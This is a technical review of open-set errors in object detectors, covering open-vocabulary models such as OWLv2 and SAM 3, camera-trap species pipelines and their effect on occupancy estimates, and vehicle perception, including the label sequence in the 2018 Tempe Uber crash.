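Open-vocabulary detectors take their class names as text when they run. A user who expects elephants can add "elephant" to the list without retraining, so the detector could correctly label the elephant that a VOC-trained detector calls a cow. But the list is still finite, and the detector can give the nearest name to an object that matches none of them. *VL-SAM-V2* (2025) points out that YOLO-World, a fast detector of this kind, needs a list from a person and cannot discover objects outside it. For these detectors, an object is unknown if the user's list has no name for it, even if the training data included it under its correct name.

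### How a name becomes a score

A text encoder turns each name into a vector, and the detector computes a vector of the same length for each region of the picture. Training on pictures with captions has taught such encoders to give a picture and its description similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

s_c = (r · t_c) / (|r| |t_c|)

Here r is the region's vector and t_c is the vector for name c. *MSPL* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard rule, which gives each region the name with the highest similarity.

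Suppose the list is "cow", "horse" and "car", and a region showing an elephant has similarities of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.15. None of these is high, but "cow" has the highest. Because similarities differ so little, many systems multiply them by a large constant before applying a softmax. With a constant of 100, "cow" scores 0.95. If the user adds "elephant" and its similarity is 0.31, "elephant" scores above 0.99 and "cow" falls below 0.01. The detector may therefore recognise elephants very well and still label one a cow if "elephant" is not on the list.

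*Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models* (2025) describes two detectors that combine pictures and text in different ways. Grounding DINO has an image encoder, a language encoder and a decoder that uses both while it refines the boxes. OWLv2 starts from encoders trained on pictures and captions, then learns from boxes that an existing detector drew on web pictures.

Labels made by a program can contain the error too. Choi and colleagues describe methods that label training pictures by matching regions to names taken from captions. These methods can label an iPod "cell phone", and a crop of someone's half-hidden feet was labeled "skateboard" because there was a skateboard in the scene.

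SAM 3, a model from Meta, takes one short phrase at a time and predicts whether each of 200 candidate objects matches it. Because it evaluates each name separately, it can reject "cow", "horse" and "car" for the same object, but it can also accept two names for one object.

### Seven detectors with the right names removed

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of this error in open-vocabulary detectors, reported in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*. They ran seven detectors twice on 4,952 COCO pictures. In the first run, the list of class names given to each detector contained all 80 COCO names. In the second, they removed the names of every class labelled in the picture, so a picture of a cat and a couch was tested with neither name on the list. They counted every detection in the second run as an open-set error.

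The detectors made between 112,923 and 1,485,600 errors. The researchers applied no score threshold, which makes these totals less informative. The highest is exactly 300 boxes per picture, and two other detectors produced exactly 100, so the totals probably reflect the maximum number of boxes each detector may output.

The results at particular thresholds are more useful. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections from the first run, the best detector, VLDet, had a precision of only 21.9% and made about 50,000 open-set errors, or ten per picture. A threshold strict enough for 95% precision would leave about 380 errors across all the pictures, but VLDet would lose more than half of its correct detections.

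The test is harsh in some respects. Removing "cat" leaves "dog" on the list, so many of the unknown objects have a close match. COCO's labels are also incomplete, so if annotators overlooked a cup, "cup" stays on the list and a correct detection of it counts as an error. The seven detectors don't include OWLv2, Grounding DINO, YOLO-World or SAM 3, so the results show that the approach is vulnerable, but not how often current systems make the error.

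### Adding names that mean nothing

A detector could reject unknown objects if the list of class names included an entry for them to match. Most of the seven detectors already had one such entry, usually a vector of zeros. Every region's dot product with that vector is 0, so the entry sets a fixed threshold for the real names' scores and doesn't describe unfamiliar objects.

Miller and colleagues added more of these negative entries. Some were random strings such as "braxl", which they passed through the text encoder. Others were random vectors with the same average and spread as the vectors of the real names. The detector rejected any region whose best match was a negative entry. The table shows some of the results, again with no score threshold.

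| Detector | Negatives added | Correct detections | Open-set errors | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV-DETR | none | 15,818 | 1,485,600 | 43.0 |
| OV-DETR | 100 random words | 13,433 | 239,118 | 40.1 |
| OV-DETR | 100 random vectors | 14,699 | 356,380 | 42.6 |
| RegionCLIP | none | 15,752 | 493,949 | 44.6 |
| RegionCLIP | 100 random words | 15,178 | 154,262 | 44.0 |
| RegionCLIP | 5 random vectors | 8,828 | 5,062 | 27.0 |
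| Detic | none | 14,670 | 495,200 | 39.1 |
| Detic | 100 random vectors | 371 | 0 | 0.7 |
| ViLD | none | 16,011 | 1,485,600 | 46.4 |
| ViLD | 100 random words | 15,772 | 1,088,725 | 47.3 |

OV-DETR benefited most from the random vectors. With 100 of them, it made 76% fewer errors and lost only 7% of its correct detections. Detic made no errors with 100, but only because it rejected almost everything.

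Reducing errors did not always improve the detector. Adding 100 random words as negative names removed about a quarter of ViLD's errors, but precision at the threshold that keeps 95% of correct detections fell from 7.5% to 2.7%. The words probably removed mainly errors that already had low scores, while lowering the scores of some correct detections. Miller and colleagues could not explain the differences between detectors by design or training, so a user would have to test negative names on each detector separately.

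### SAM 3's separate check for presence

SAM 3 handles absent names differently. For each phrase, it predicts a presence score, the probability that the phrase applies to anything in the picture. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, define the final score of candidate i as

score_i = P(i matches the phrase | the phrase is present) × P(the phrase is present)

SAM 3's presence score serves the same purpose as objectness in the early YOLO detectors. SAM 3 learns its match scores only from pictures that contain the phrase, so it relies on the presence score to reject absent phrases.

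In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) prompted SAM 3 with things that were not in the picture. It correctly returned nothing 99.6% of the time, but only 22.4% of the time when they fixed the presence score at 1. The presence score thus prevents most false acceptances in SAM 3, though the 22.4% figure is low partly because the model was never trained to give low match scores to absent phrases.

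The 99.6% is an average over three sets of prompts. Two of them use "camouflaged object" or "salient object", phrases that SAM 3 seldom accepts even when they apply. The third uses ordinary category names from LVIS, and for the average to be this high, SAM 3 must have rejected at least 98.6% of those. However, the test used categories that annotators had verified as absent, without selecting for the harder cases where the absent category resembles something in the picture, such as "cow" for a picture of an elephant.

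SAM 3 can still accept a wrong name when something in the picture resembles the object named. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, edited photographs so that an object looked like something else or appeared in a misleading setting. With a teddy bear in a snowy scene, SAM 3 accepted "polar bear" with high confidence and outlined the toy. Across 2,146 edited pictures, the models tested often produced accurate outlines for the wrong name. Because the pictures were made to mislead, the results don't give an error rate for ordinary photographs, but they show that a presence score does not rule the error out. SAM 3 can also avoid the error, as in the example by Görnhardt and colleagues, where it found no cow although another detector had labelled an elephant as one.

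The presence score also applies to the whole picture, so a real cow can cause SAM 3 to mislabel another animal as a cow. Suppose an elephant has a match score of 0.8 for "cow". If the picture contains no cow and the presence score is 0.05, the elephant's final score is 0.04 and SAM 3 reports nothing. If a real cow stands beside the elephant and the presence score is 0.98, the elephant's final score rises to 0.78, above the usual threshold of 0.5, and SAM 3 labels it a cow. Training on pictures that contain cows should teach SAM 3 to give other animals lower match scores, so the problem may be smaller in practice.

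Training on difficult wrong names may help as much as the presence score does. Carion and colleagues measured how well SAM 3 judges whether a phrase applies to a picture, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect judgement and 0 for guessing. In shortened training runs, adding the presence score raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.82. In separate runs, pairing each picture with 30 absent phrases that an earlier version of SAM 3 had wrongly accepted raised it from 0.44 to 0.68. The gains aren't directly comparable because the runs differed. The full model reached 0.82, compared with 0.94 for people.

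The presence score also rejects objects that are in the image. Wu and colleagues found that SAM 3 accepted "glass" in 93% of pictures of transparent objects, but "see-through object" in only 1%. In pictures of camouflaged animals, it accepted the animal's own name 67% of the time and "camouflaged animal" 6% of the time. A user who tries to catch unknown objects with a vague phrase may therefore find very few.

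### What fine-tuning on a short list costs

Companies often adapt a broadly trained detector to their own classes with a few hundred pictures. Bui, Moon and colleagues (*Losing the name before the box*, 2026) tested what happens to everything else the detector had learned. They fine-tuned OWLv2 on 185 pictures with 22 classes, then tested it on 21,861 COCO objects from classes outside those 22. OWLv2 still takes names as text after fine-tuning, so they could give it the names of these other classes and check whether it recognised the objects. Figures for the fine-tuned detector are averages over five training runs.

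| Measure for OWLv2 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| mAP on the 22 new classes | 63.79 | 79.77 |
| Average precision on COCO classes outside the list | 55.64 | 7.17 |
| Share of those objects boxed at IoU 0.5 | 97.96% | 78.00% |
| Share of those objects boxed at IoU 0.7 | 90.06% | 37.82% |

An object counts as boxed if any of the detector's 300 top-ranked boxes overlaps it enough, whatever the box's label or score. OWLv2 therefore still boxed most of these objects but had lost most of its ability to name them. Looser boxes probably explain some of the 87% fall in average precision, since the share of objects boxed at IoU 0.7 fell by more than half. But average precision fell by more than either box measure.

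The usual test doesn't reveal this loss because it uses pictures labelled only for the 22 new classes, and on those the detector improved. Training less of the network limited the loss. When fine-tuning changed no more than two of the vision layers, OWLv2 still boxed 97.68% of the outside objects at IoU 0.5. But OWLv2 lost a larger share of its average precision than of its boxes at all six fine-tuning depths that Bui and colleagues tried.

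The study measures how much of its ability to box and name objects a detector loses, but it does not count open-set errors. After fine-tuning, an elephant might get one of the 22 new labels or score below the threshold, and the results don't show which is more common. They do show that adding "elephant" back to the list of class names may no longer work, even though the main advantage of this kind of detector is that users can add names.

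Detectors may lose boxes during fine-tuning because it treats unlabelled objects as background, as ordinary training does. Bui and colleagues tested this on YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, which had also lost boxes. During fine-tuning, they excluded unlabelled regions from the objectness training if the original detector had given them an object score of at least 0.5. This recovered only 4.6% to 15.7% of the drop in boxed objects at IoU 0.5. In Faster R-CNN, extending the exclusion to the second stage's background class raised the recovery to about 20%, so most of the loss had another cause.

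Ranking explains much more of the loss. YOLOX produces 8,400 candidate boxes per picture, and counting all of them instead of the top 300 recovered 87% to 92% of the loss at IoU 0.5. The boxes were still there, but the fine-tuned detector ranked them too low. Neither test was run on OWLv2, so its losses may have other causes.

Bui and colleagues also found that averaging the fine-tuned and original networks, with a quarter of the weight on the original, recovered some of the lost boxes in three other detectors. This lowered mAP on the new classes by at most 2.47 points. They did not show that averaging restores lost names in OWLv2.

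After fine-tuning, SAM 3 also became worse at judging whether a phrase applies to an image. Wu and colleagues trained it on seven tasks, such as finding shadows and camouflaged objects, and its correlation score for this judgment fell from 0.815 to 0.740 or 0.707, depending on the training method. This score is closer to a measure of open-set errors because it falls when SAM 3 accepts names of absent objects, but it also falls when SAM 3 rejects names that do apply.

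### Would a long enough list solve the problem?

The case for large vocabularies is strong. Most open-set errors in the standard tests involve ordinary things that a user can name, such as zebras, elephants and laptops. SAM 3's training data includes 4 million different phrases, so few everyday objects are new to it. Broad training also helps a detector find unusual things. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested detectors on unexpected objects in the road. Faster R-CNN scored below 2.5% on a measure that combines precision and recall, far behind the open-vocabulary detectors.

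A list of class names might even include an entry for everything else. *YOLO-UniOW* (2024) describes a detector given the names of 40 COCO classes and a trained "unknown" entry. In example pictures, it also found objects from the other 40 classes. On this view, the elephant was labelled as a cow because the list was too short, and longer lists will prevent such errors.

A longer list also gives every object more wrong names to match. If SAM 3 wrongly accepted each absent name in 0.4% of pictures, a list of 1,000 absent names would produce an average of four false names per picture. When Miller and colleagues gave image classifiers extra names related to the existing ImageNet classes, the classifiers became less accurate on the original classes and worse at separating known from unknown. The researchers did not repeat this test on detectors, so it is weaker evidence for them.

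Listing a class name also helps only if the detector has learned to match that name to the right objects. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 performs poorly on specialised terms, such as types of aircraft, without further training. That training could cause the kind of loss that Bui and colleagues measured.

Large vocabularies should therefore remove many errors on objects that a user can foresee and the detector knows well. They help much less with objects that nobody thought to name. For example, a user who wants to find only cows and horses has little reason to type "elephant" until the detector has counted an elephant as a cow.

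## What does the error do to wildlife surveys that use camera traps?

A camera trap takes a picture when an animal moves in front of it. Ecologists set out networks of these cameras to learn which species live where, and one survey can produce millions of pictures. Many projects sort them with an object detector that finds the animals, followed by an image classifier that identifies their species.

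The detector is usually MegaDetector, which has three classes: animal, person and vehicle. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes it as the standard tool for this step. Its creator Dan Morris, quoted in *GreenCrossingAI* (2025), says people mainly use it to remove empty pictures. MegaDetector does not identify species, so the pipeline crops each animal out of the picture and passes the crop to a classifier. Google's SpeciesNet, a widely used classifier, has 2,498 labels and was trained on more than 65 million pictures.

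### A correct box with a wrong name

The broad "animal" class solves part of the problem. If MegaDetector draws a box around a species that was not in its training data and labels it "animal", the label is correct. But the classifier that runs next can only assign names from its own list, so it can still give the species the wrong name.

*DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind for African forests. Its classifier assigns one of 61 animal classes to every animal that MegaDetector finds, and the pipeline reports "blank" only if MegaDetector finds nothing. An animal outside those classes is therefore mislabeled as one of them. The previous version had 35 classes in total, and the longer list prevents this error only for the species it adds.

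The two-stage design also removes a safeguard of closed-set detectors, which can reject an elephant as background. MegaDetector accepts the elephant as an animal before the classifier runs, so only a rule applied to the classifier's scores can prevent a wrong label.

Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested several models on 31,131 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. The best, DeepFaune-SSA, combines MegaDetector with a classifier for 33 African species and groups. The classifier's list includes the tantalus monkey but not the vervet monkey, and the crested porcupine but not the Cape porcupine. Fergus counted the listed relative's name as correct for vervet monkeys and Cape porcupines, and did the same for jackals that the original labels did not identify to species. These groups made up 3,453 pictures, and the published accuracies imply that the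 classifier gave the relative's name in roughly nine out of ten.

Labelling a vervet "tantalus monkey" is good enough for an alert about monkeys, but in a species survey every such label is a false record. We can't tell from the class list whether the training pictures included any vervets.

### What SpeciesNet does when it is unsure

Google's *SpeciesNet* can give a broader label instead of a species, according to its documentation. The program first checks for people, vehicles and blank pictures. If the best species score is too low, it tries the genus, then the family, order, class and kingdom, until it reaches a group with a high enough score. If none has one, the program reports "animal" when MegaDetector is reasonably confident, and "unknown" otherwise.

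Suppose a camera trap photographs an antelope that is not on the classifier's list, and the classifier gives 0.40 to impala, 0.30 to eland and 0.20 to other members of the cattle and antelope family. No single species scores high enough to report, but the scores add up to 0.90 for the family, so the program can correctly report the family. If the classifier gives 0.90 to impala alone, the program wrongly reports an impala. The fallback therefore prevents the error only when the classifier's score is low or spread over several relatives.

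Users can also tell SpeciesNet which country a picture comes from. If its rules exclude a species from that country, the program replaces the species name with a broader group. This should remove many false names, such as a kangaroo reported in England, but it could also hide a new arrival. An escaped kangaroo in England would be labelled only as a broader group, even if the classifier recognised it. The output file keeps the classifier's original top five names, which someone looking for new arrivals could check.

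*Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that SpeciesNet found 99.4% of the pictures containing animals in projects held out from training. It named a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were right, so it gave a wrong species name about 4.6% of the time.

In Fergus's test, with the country supplied, SpeciesNet named a species in only 57% of pictures, and 93.6% of those names were right, so about 3.6% of all pictures got the wrong species. Another 31.7% got a correct but broader label, such as the cattle and antelope family for a buffalo, and 7.8% got a wrong broader label, such as the deer family for an African antelope. On these unfamiliar sites SpeciesNet mostly became less specific, as its designers intended. But the test used well-known African animals, most of them presumably on SpeciesNet's list, so it gives little evidence about how SpeciesNet handles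 species missing from that list.

### New places and new species

Much of the research on camera-trap errors concerns known species photographed in new places. In 2018 Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed that classifiers do worse at camera sites absent from training, and that they may rely on the backgrounds they learned. *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps* reports that the best of six classifiers was 95.6% accurate at locations used in training and 68.7% accurate at others. The correct species was among the available labels in both cases, so better training could improve the result. In a survey of a new region, a classifier may misidentify known species against new backgrounds and also give known labels to species it was never trained on.

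Two studies from 2025 tested classifiers on species they had not been trained to name. *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino, then tested them on impala, zebra, cheetah, giraffe, wildebeest and hippo. These species were chosen mostly because they can resemble the known animals in camera-trap pictures. Each classifier used a fixed, pretrained network to compute features and a small trained part to name the animal.

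The highest softmax score separated known from unseen species with an AUROC of 74% in the best of four pretrained networks. The researchers then chose a threshold using some pictures of the unseen species, an advantage a real survey would not have. With this threshold, the classifier rejected 72% of the unseen animals and labeled the other 28% as known species. The threshold also reduced the share of elephants labeled correctly from 90% to 65%, and of rhinos from 53% to 16%.

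SpeciesNet, one of the four networks, had an AUROC of 52%, barely better than chance. This isn't a fair test of SpeciesNet, because the researchers had to convert its weights to another format and could not guarantee that the conversion was stable. The converted version identified only 8% of the lions correctly.

In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) got better results with a newer pretrained network, BioCLIP-2. They trained one classifier on 10 African classes and another on 18 classes relevant to Sweden, and tested both mainly on African species outside those classes. The table shows the FPR95 (lower is better) of four methods, the last three of which also use the network's internal features.

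| Method | African classifier (%) | Swedish classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 19.2 | 28.9 |
| ViM | 14.4 | 16.2 |
| NNGuide | 28.7 | 8.8 |
| PostMax | 18.3 | 58.5 |

NNGuide was the best of these methods for the Swedish classifier and the worst for the African one, so a survey team can't assume that a method will work as well on its own animals as on someone else's.

The rates in a real survey could be higher or lower than these. The researchers chose unseen species that look like known ones, which makes the test hard, but they also removed very dark and very bright pictures and those with more than one animal. BioCLIP-2's training pictures probably included many of the "unseen" species, since its developers trained it on a very wide range of living things. Differences between the photo collections may also have made the African animals easier for the Swedish classifier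 to reject.

Newly described species cannot appear on earlier lists. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) reports that a camera-trap survey in Colombia photographed *Coendou vossi*, a porcupine that biologists described in a 2025 revision. ChatGPT gave it an older name that the revision had replaced.

Paez Salamanca also tested GPT-5.2, an earlier general-purpose model from OpenAI, on 10,000 photographs of vertebrates found in Colombia. For species at the 10th percentile for number of photographs online, estimated accuracy was 41% for mammals and 6% to 12% for most other groups. The instructions required a species name even when the model was unsure, so the test measured accuracy without an option to abstain. The results don't provide an error rate for camera-trap classifiers.

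### How false records change an occupancy estimate

Ecologists often use camera-trap records to estimate occupancy, the share of sites where a species lives. They leave cameras out for many nights because an animal can be present without being photographed. In a survey of southern brown bandicoots, *An Integrated Multi‐Scale Approach to Habitat Modelling and Conservation* assumes a 19% chance of detecting a resident animal each night. Over 14 nights, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.81¹⁴, or 94.8%.

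False records accumulate over the nights of a survey. If a pipeline wrongly reports an absent species on 2% of nights, the chance of at least one false record at a site in 30 nights is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Suppose the species lives at 20 of 100 sites and the cameras record it at all 20. About 36 of the other 80 sites will also have a record, so the species appears to occupy 56% of sites instead of 20%. A standard occupancy model would not correct this, because it allows for missed animals but treats every record as true. Its estimate would be at least 56%.

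Royle and Link (2006) extended the model to allow for false records. Let ψ be the share of occupied sites, p the nightly chance of a record at an occupied site, and q the nightly chance of a false record at an unoccupied one. The probability of a particular sequence of results with records on y of T nights is

ψ p^y (1 − p)^(T − y) + (1 − ψ) q^y (1 − q)^(T − y)

The first term applies if the site is occupied, and the second if it isn't. With ψ = 0.2, p = 0.3 and q = 0.02, a site with one record in 30 nights has a 0.02% chance of being occupied. With five records, the chance is 98%. In practice, the model has to estimate all three values from the records. Swapping p with q and ψ with 1 − ψ gives the same probability, so the model also needs an assumption, usually that p is greater than q.

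An unlisted species can defeat this correction because its false records cluster at the sites where it lives. Suppose a lookalike lives at one in ten of the unoccupied sites and gets the wrong name on 20% of nights there. The average rate across unoccupied sites is still 2%, but each site with the lookalike now has about six false records. With the values above, the model would classify most of those sites as occupied. Repeated records are unlikely to come from occasional mistakes, but a lookalike that keeps passing the camera can produce them. Expert checks of some pictures from each site would help to distinguish the lookalike from the listed species.

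There is good evidence that automated labels can work well in ecological models. Washington State Magazine's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026) reports that researchers from Washington State University and Google processed pictures from Washington state and Glacier National Park without human review. For most mammals, the resulting models of where species live were very similar to those based on expert labels, according to The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026). This is strong evidence for familiar mammals in well-studied places, but weaker evidence for a species that the classifier cannot name, because the model for that species could be wrong even if most others were right.

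### Missed invasions and false rarities

The most harmful result may be a missed invasion. If the model labels a newly arrived species as a common native one, the error adds a few records to a long list, and nobody has a reason to check them. Known invasive species are easier to search for. *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet* (Sharma and Zhao, 2026), for example, applies SpeciesNet to pictures of feral cats and pigs in Queensland.

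Shortening the list to local species makes new arrivals harder to find, but it improves accuracy on the resident species. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) compares classifiers that choose only among the species expected at each camera with classifiers that choose among 1,096 classes. All the models did worse with the longer list, because it contained more similar species to confuse. An operator who wants the best accuracy on resident animals therefore has a reason to leave potential invaders off the list.

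Retraining can add missing species to a model if someone knows which ones to add. Birch and Morris describe an Australian group that trained a version of SpeciesNet to recognise local animals missing from the original model's list, including the musky rat-kangaroo.

A new arrival can also go unnamed when it shares a picture with another animal. By default, SpeciesNet classifies only the box with the highest detection confidence in each picture, according to the documentation reproduced on its Ecosyste.ms page. A separate script classifies every box.

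False records of rare animals can send rangers or money to the wrong place. In Fergus's test, DeepFaune-SSA labelled 76 pictures of aardvarks as giant pangolins and 68 pictures of eland as bongos, although the test pictures contained no giant pangolins or bongos. All four animals are on the classifier's list, so these were confusions between known classes, but an open-set error would put the same kind of false record into a survey. Paez Salamanca points out that the opposite mistake, labelling a threatened species as a common one, can make a site seem less worth protecting.

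### Devices that act on a label

Some camera-trap systems act on a detection before anyone checks the image. Since September 2026, a project in Kenya has used three cameras to reduce conflict between people and elephants. Fergus describes how an elephant detection sends an email that opens a valve on the water supply to a well shared with the local community. The system uses YOLO26x, a one-stage closed-set detector, so it can make open-set errors. If it labels another animal as an elephant with a score above the alert threshold (0.50 by default), the valve opens unnecessarily.

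Missed elephants may be the greater problem there. Every picture in Fergus's test contained an animal, but the same detector found none in about a quarter of them.

A wrong label can do more harm when the device is meant to frighten or catch an animal. Muthivhi and colleagues mention systems that drive off wildlife with buzzers or electronic firecrackers. A wrong label would have more serious consequences in an automatic trap for feral cats. Suppose such a trap in Australia catches any animal its classifier labels "cat", and the classifier has no class for quolls, native predators about the size of a small cat. If 50 quolls and 5 cats pass the trap, and the classifier labels 10% of the quolls and all of the cats as "cat", the trap catches five of each. Half the catch is native wildlife, even though the trap let 90% of the quolls pass. Alarm systems that search for rare events have the same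 problem.

Raising the threshold would protect only the quolls with low "cat" scores. If a trap held the animal unharmed until a person checked it, a misidentified quoll could be released, but a poison device would make the error irreversible.

### What human review catches

Human review works well against confident errors if people look at every animal. The Idaho Department of Fish and Game uses SpeciesNet for a first pass and then has people verify the species, according to Birch and Morris. In a test described in *Developing custom computer vision models with Njobvu‐AI*, reviewers checked every picture with a predicted animal scoring at least 0.25. For each camera deployment, they also checked at least 100 pictures that the model had marked as empty, where possible. The first check can catch a wrong label whatever its score, and the second can catch animals that the detector missed.

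Checking every label takes up much of the time that automation saves, so a team may prefer to review only labels with low confidence scores. That would miss errors the detector makes with high confidence. For example, a reviewer who checks only scores below 0.8 would not see a giraffe labelled as a horse with a score of 0.96.

Checking a random sample of pictures can reveal confident errors but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a survey has 10,000 pictures labelled "cat", and five of them show a newly arrived species. A random sample of 100 has only about a 5% chance of including any of the five. To have a 95% chance, reviewers would need to check about 4,500 pictures.

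False records of rare animals are much easier to catch than an invasive animal labelled as a common species. A reviewer can check every picture labelled "giant pangolin", because there are few of them and the label itself is a reason for suspicion. When an invasive animal is labelled as a common species, nothing about the label suggests that the picture needs checking.

Reviewers could instead look first at the pictures that seem least familiar to the model. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) tests this approach on 163,560 pictures from the Serengeti. The system learns 10 species, including elephant, giraffe and zebra, and later receives pictures of 15 others, including buffalo, cheetah and warthog. The pictures arrive in batches of ten, and the system can request human labels for a limited share of them. On many kinds of novelty, a system designed to detect new species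 and conditions did better than one that ignored them. But its method for learning from the human labels brought disappointing gains and needed far too much computing.

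## What does the error do in vehicle perception?

An automated vehicle uses an object's label almost immediately to predict what the object will do, and chooses its speed and path accordingly. This leaves little time to catch a wrong label, whereas ecologists may have weeks to find one when a camera-trap pipeline mislabels an animal.

### What a label tells the vehicle

A driving system typically works in three steps. Perception finds and labels objects, prediction estimates where each one will go, and planning picks a path that avoids them.

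*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an unusually detailed public account of how labels feed into prediction. In this report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, examines a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a woman.

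Uber's system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It usually used the label to assign the object a goal. For example, it normally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. The system combined this goal with the object's tracking history, a record of where the object had been, to generate several possible paths for the object.

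A label can also indicate size and right of way. If the sensors see only the back of a truck, the label suggests how far the rest of it extends. A car must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but not for every bus. Some wrong labels matter less than others. The system will probably still predict that a truck labelled as a car will follow its lane, although the planner may underestimate the truck's length.

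### A camel crossing the road

Suppose a camel is crossing the road 60 m ahead of a car whose detector has no camel class. The car is travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph). The camel is in the next lane, 4 m from the car's path, and is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, so it will enter the path in 2.7 seconds, 0.3 seconds before the car arrives. Braking at 7 m/s² would stop the car in 20²/(2 × 7), or about 29 m, so the car can still stop in time if it predicts the collision now.

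If the detector labels the camel "vehicle", a system with Uber's rules may expect it to continue along its lane, so the car keeps its speed and is likely to crash. The label "pedestrian" is also wrong, but a crash is unlikely because the system may predict from the camel's movement that it will cross, and brake.

If the detector ignores the camel, the car also keeps its speed unless another sensor detects the animal. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that the later parts of the system then have nothing to act on and no sign that anything is missing.

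Whether reporting the camel as an unknown obstacle is the safest option depends on how the planner handles unknown obstacles. Uber's system treated "other" objects as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the vehicle's path. Under that rule, the car would not react until the camel was about 7 m away. A planner that extended the camel's observed movement in a straight line would predict the collision at 60 m, without needing the camel's class.

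### Tests on unusual road objects

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is an early large test of this problem, built from three collections of real driving scenes. It contains 1,500 scenes with 5,937 objects in 34 classes. Each object blocked the vehicle's path or was about to, and was either outside the common classes or an unusual example of one. More than 90% of the objects belonged to uncommon classes. These included dogs and strollers, but most were traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment.

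The researchers tested detectors trained on three large driving datasets. The highest average recall was 12.8%, from a RetinaNet trained on BDD100K. The same detector had reached 40.4% on BDD100K's own validation images. Even at a lenient IoU threshold of 0.5, the best detector found only about a quarter of the objects.

Even these figures overstate how well the detectors did, because a box counted whatever its label, so a dog labelled "pedestrian" was a success. The detectors could also return many boxes per picture, and when Li and colleagues limited them to ten, none had an average recall above 5.7%. CODA therefore shows that detectors miss many unusual objects, but it doesn't measure how often they make open-set errors.

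Unusual examples of known classes also contributed to the poor results. The same RetinaNet had an average recall of 27.5%, well below its usual level, on pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles photographed in other countries.

Ilyas and colleagues report figures closer to an error rate. They trained a detector on ordinary street scenes with seven known classes, such as car, pedestrian and bicycle, and tested it on three collections of images containing unusual objects. They counted an unusual object as found if the detector boxed it under any label. The detector could assign only the known labels, so every unusual object it found was mislabeled and the rest were ignored.

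| Test collection | Unknown objects | Boxed with a known label | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 (25.5%) | 415 (74.5%) |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 (60.9%) | 286 (39.1%) |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 (28.7%) | 1,375 (71.3%) |

RoadObstacle shows small objects scattered on the road, seen from roughly where a vehicle's camera would be. RoadAnomaly consists of pictures from the web, some with flocks of sheep, and shows objects from different viewpoints and at different scales. The detector may have boxed more of the RoadAnomaly objects because they were larger or looked more like its known classes.

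Small obstacles on the road were ignored almost three times as often as they were mislabeled. A different confidence threshold would change these shares. Training on synthetic unknowns raised the share of obstacles found on RoadObstacle to 85%.

These tests, like CODA's, evaluate a detector on individual camera images. A vehicle captures many images of an object as it approaches, and may have other sensors, so missing the object in one image doesn't mean the vehicle will hit it.

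### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's test vehicle was driving itself at about 45 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road outside a crosswalk. The vehicle's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The table uses the timeline from NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
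| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's path |

Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history. At 4.2 seconds it had a "vehicle" with no past positions, so it predicted no movement. By 3.9 seconds the label had lasted long enough to provide some history, and the system predicted that the "vehicle" would drive along the next lane. Then the label changed again. The sensors had followed the woman across the road, but the system never combined her positions into a path that crossed its own.

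The delay left the vehicle too little room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 m away and could have stopped in about 29 m by braking at 7 m/s², the maximum the system allowed. When it recognised the danger at 1.2 seconds before impact, it had about 22 m left and needed about 27 m.

The system then held back from braking for another second, a delay Uber had added to keep it from reacting to false alarms. By then, hard braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision. In that situation, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the vehicle gradually, so it did not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact.

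The system had a pedestrian class, so the crash was not an open-set error. The system failed to recognise a known class in an unexpected setting, and its prediction then failed too. According to NTSB, it did not label the woman a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design had not allowed for. The sequence of labels doesn't show whether Uber had trained the system on people pushing bicycles. In the timeline, the labels come from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), not from a camera detector of the kind discussed so far.

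The case is still relevant to unknown objects because an object that fits no class well could easily get a different label from one moment to the next. A system that discards an object's history whenever its label changes would then fail to predict its movement.

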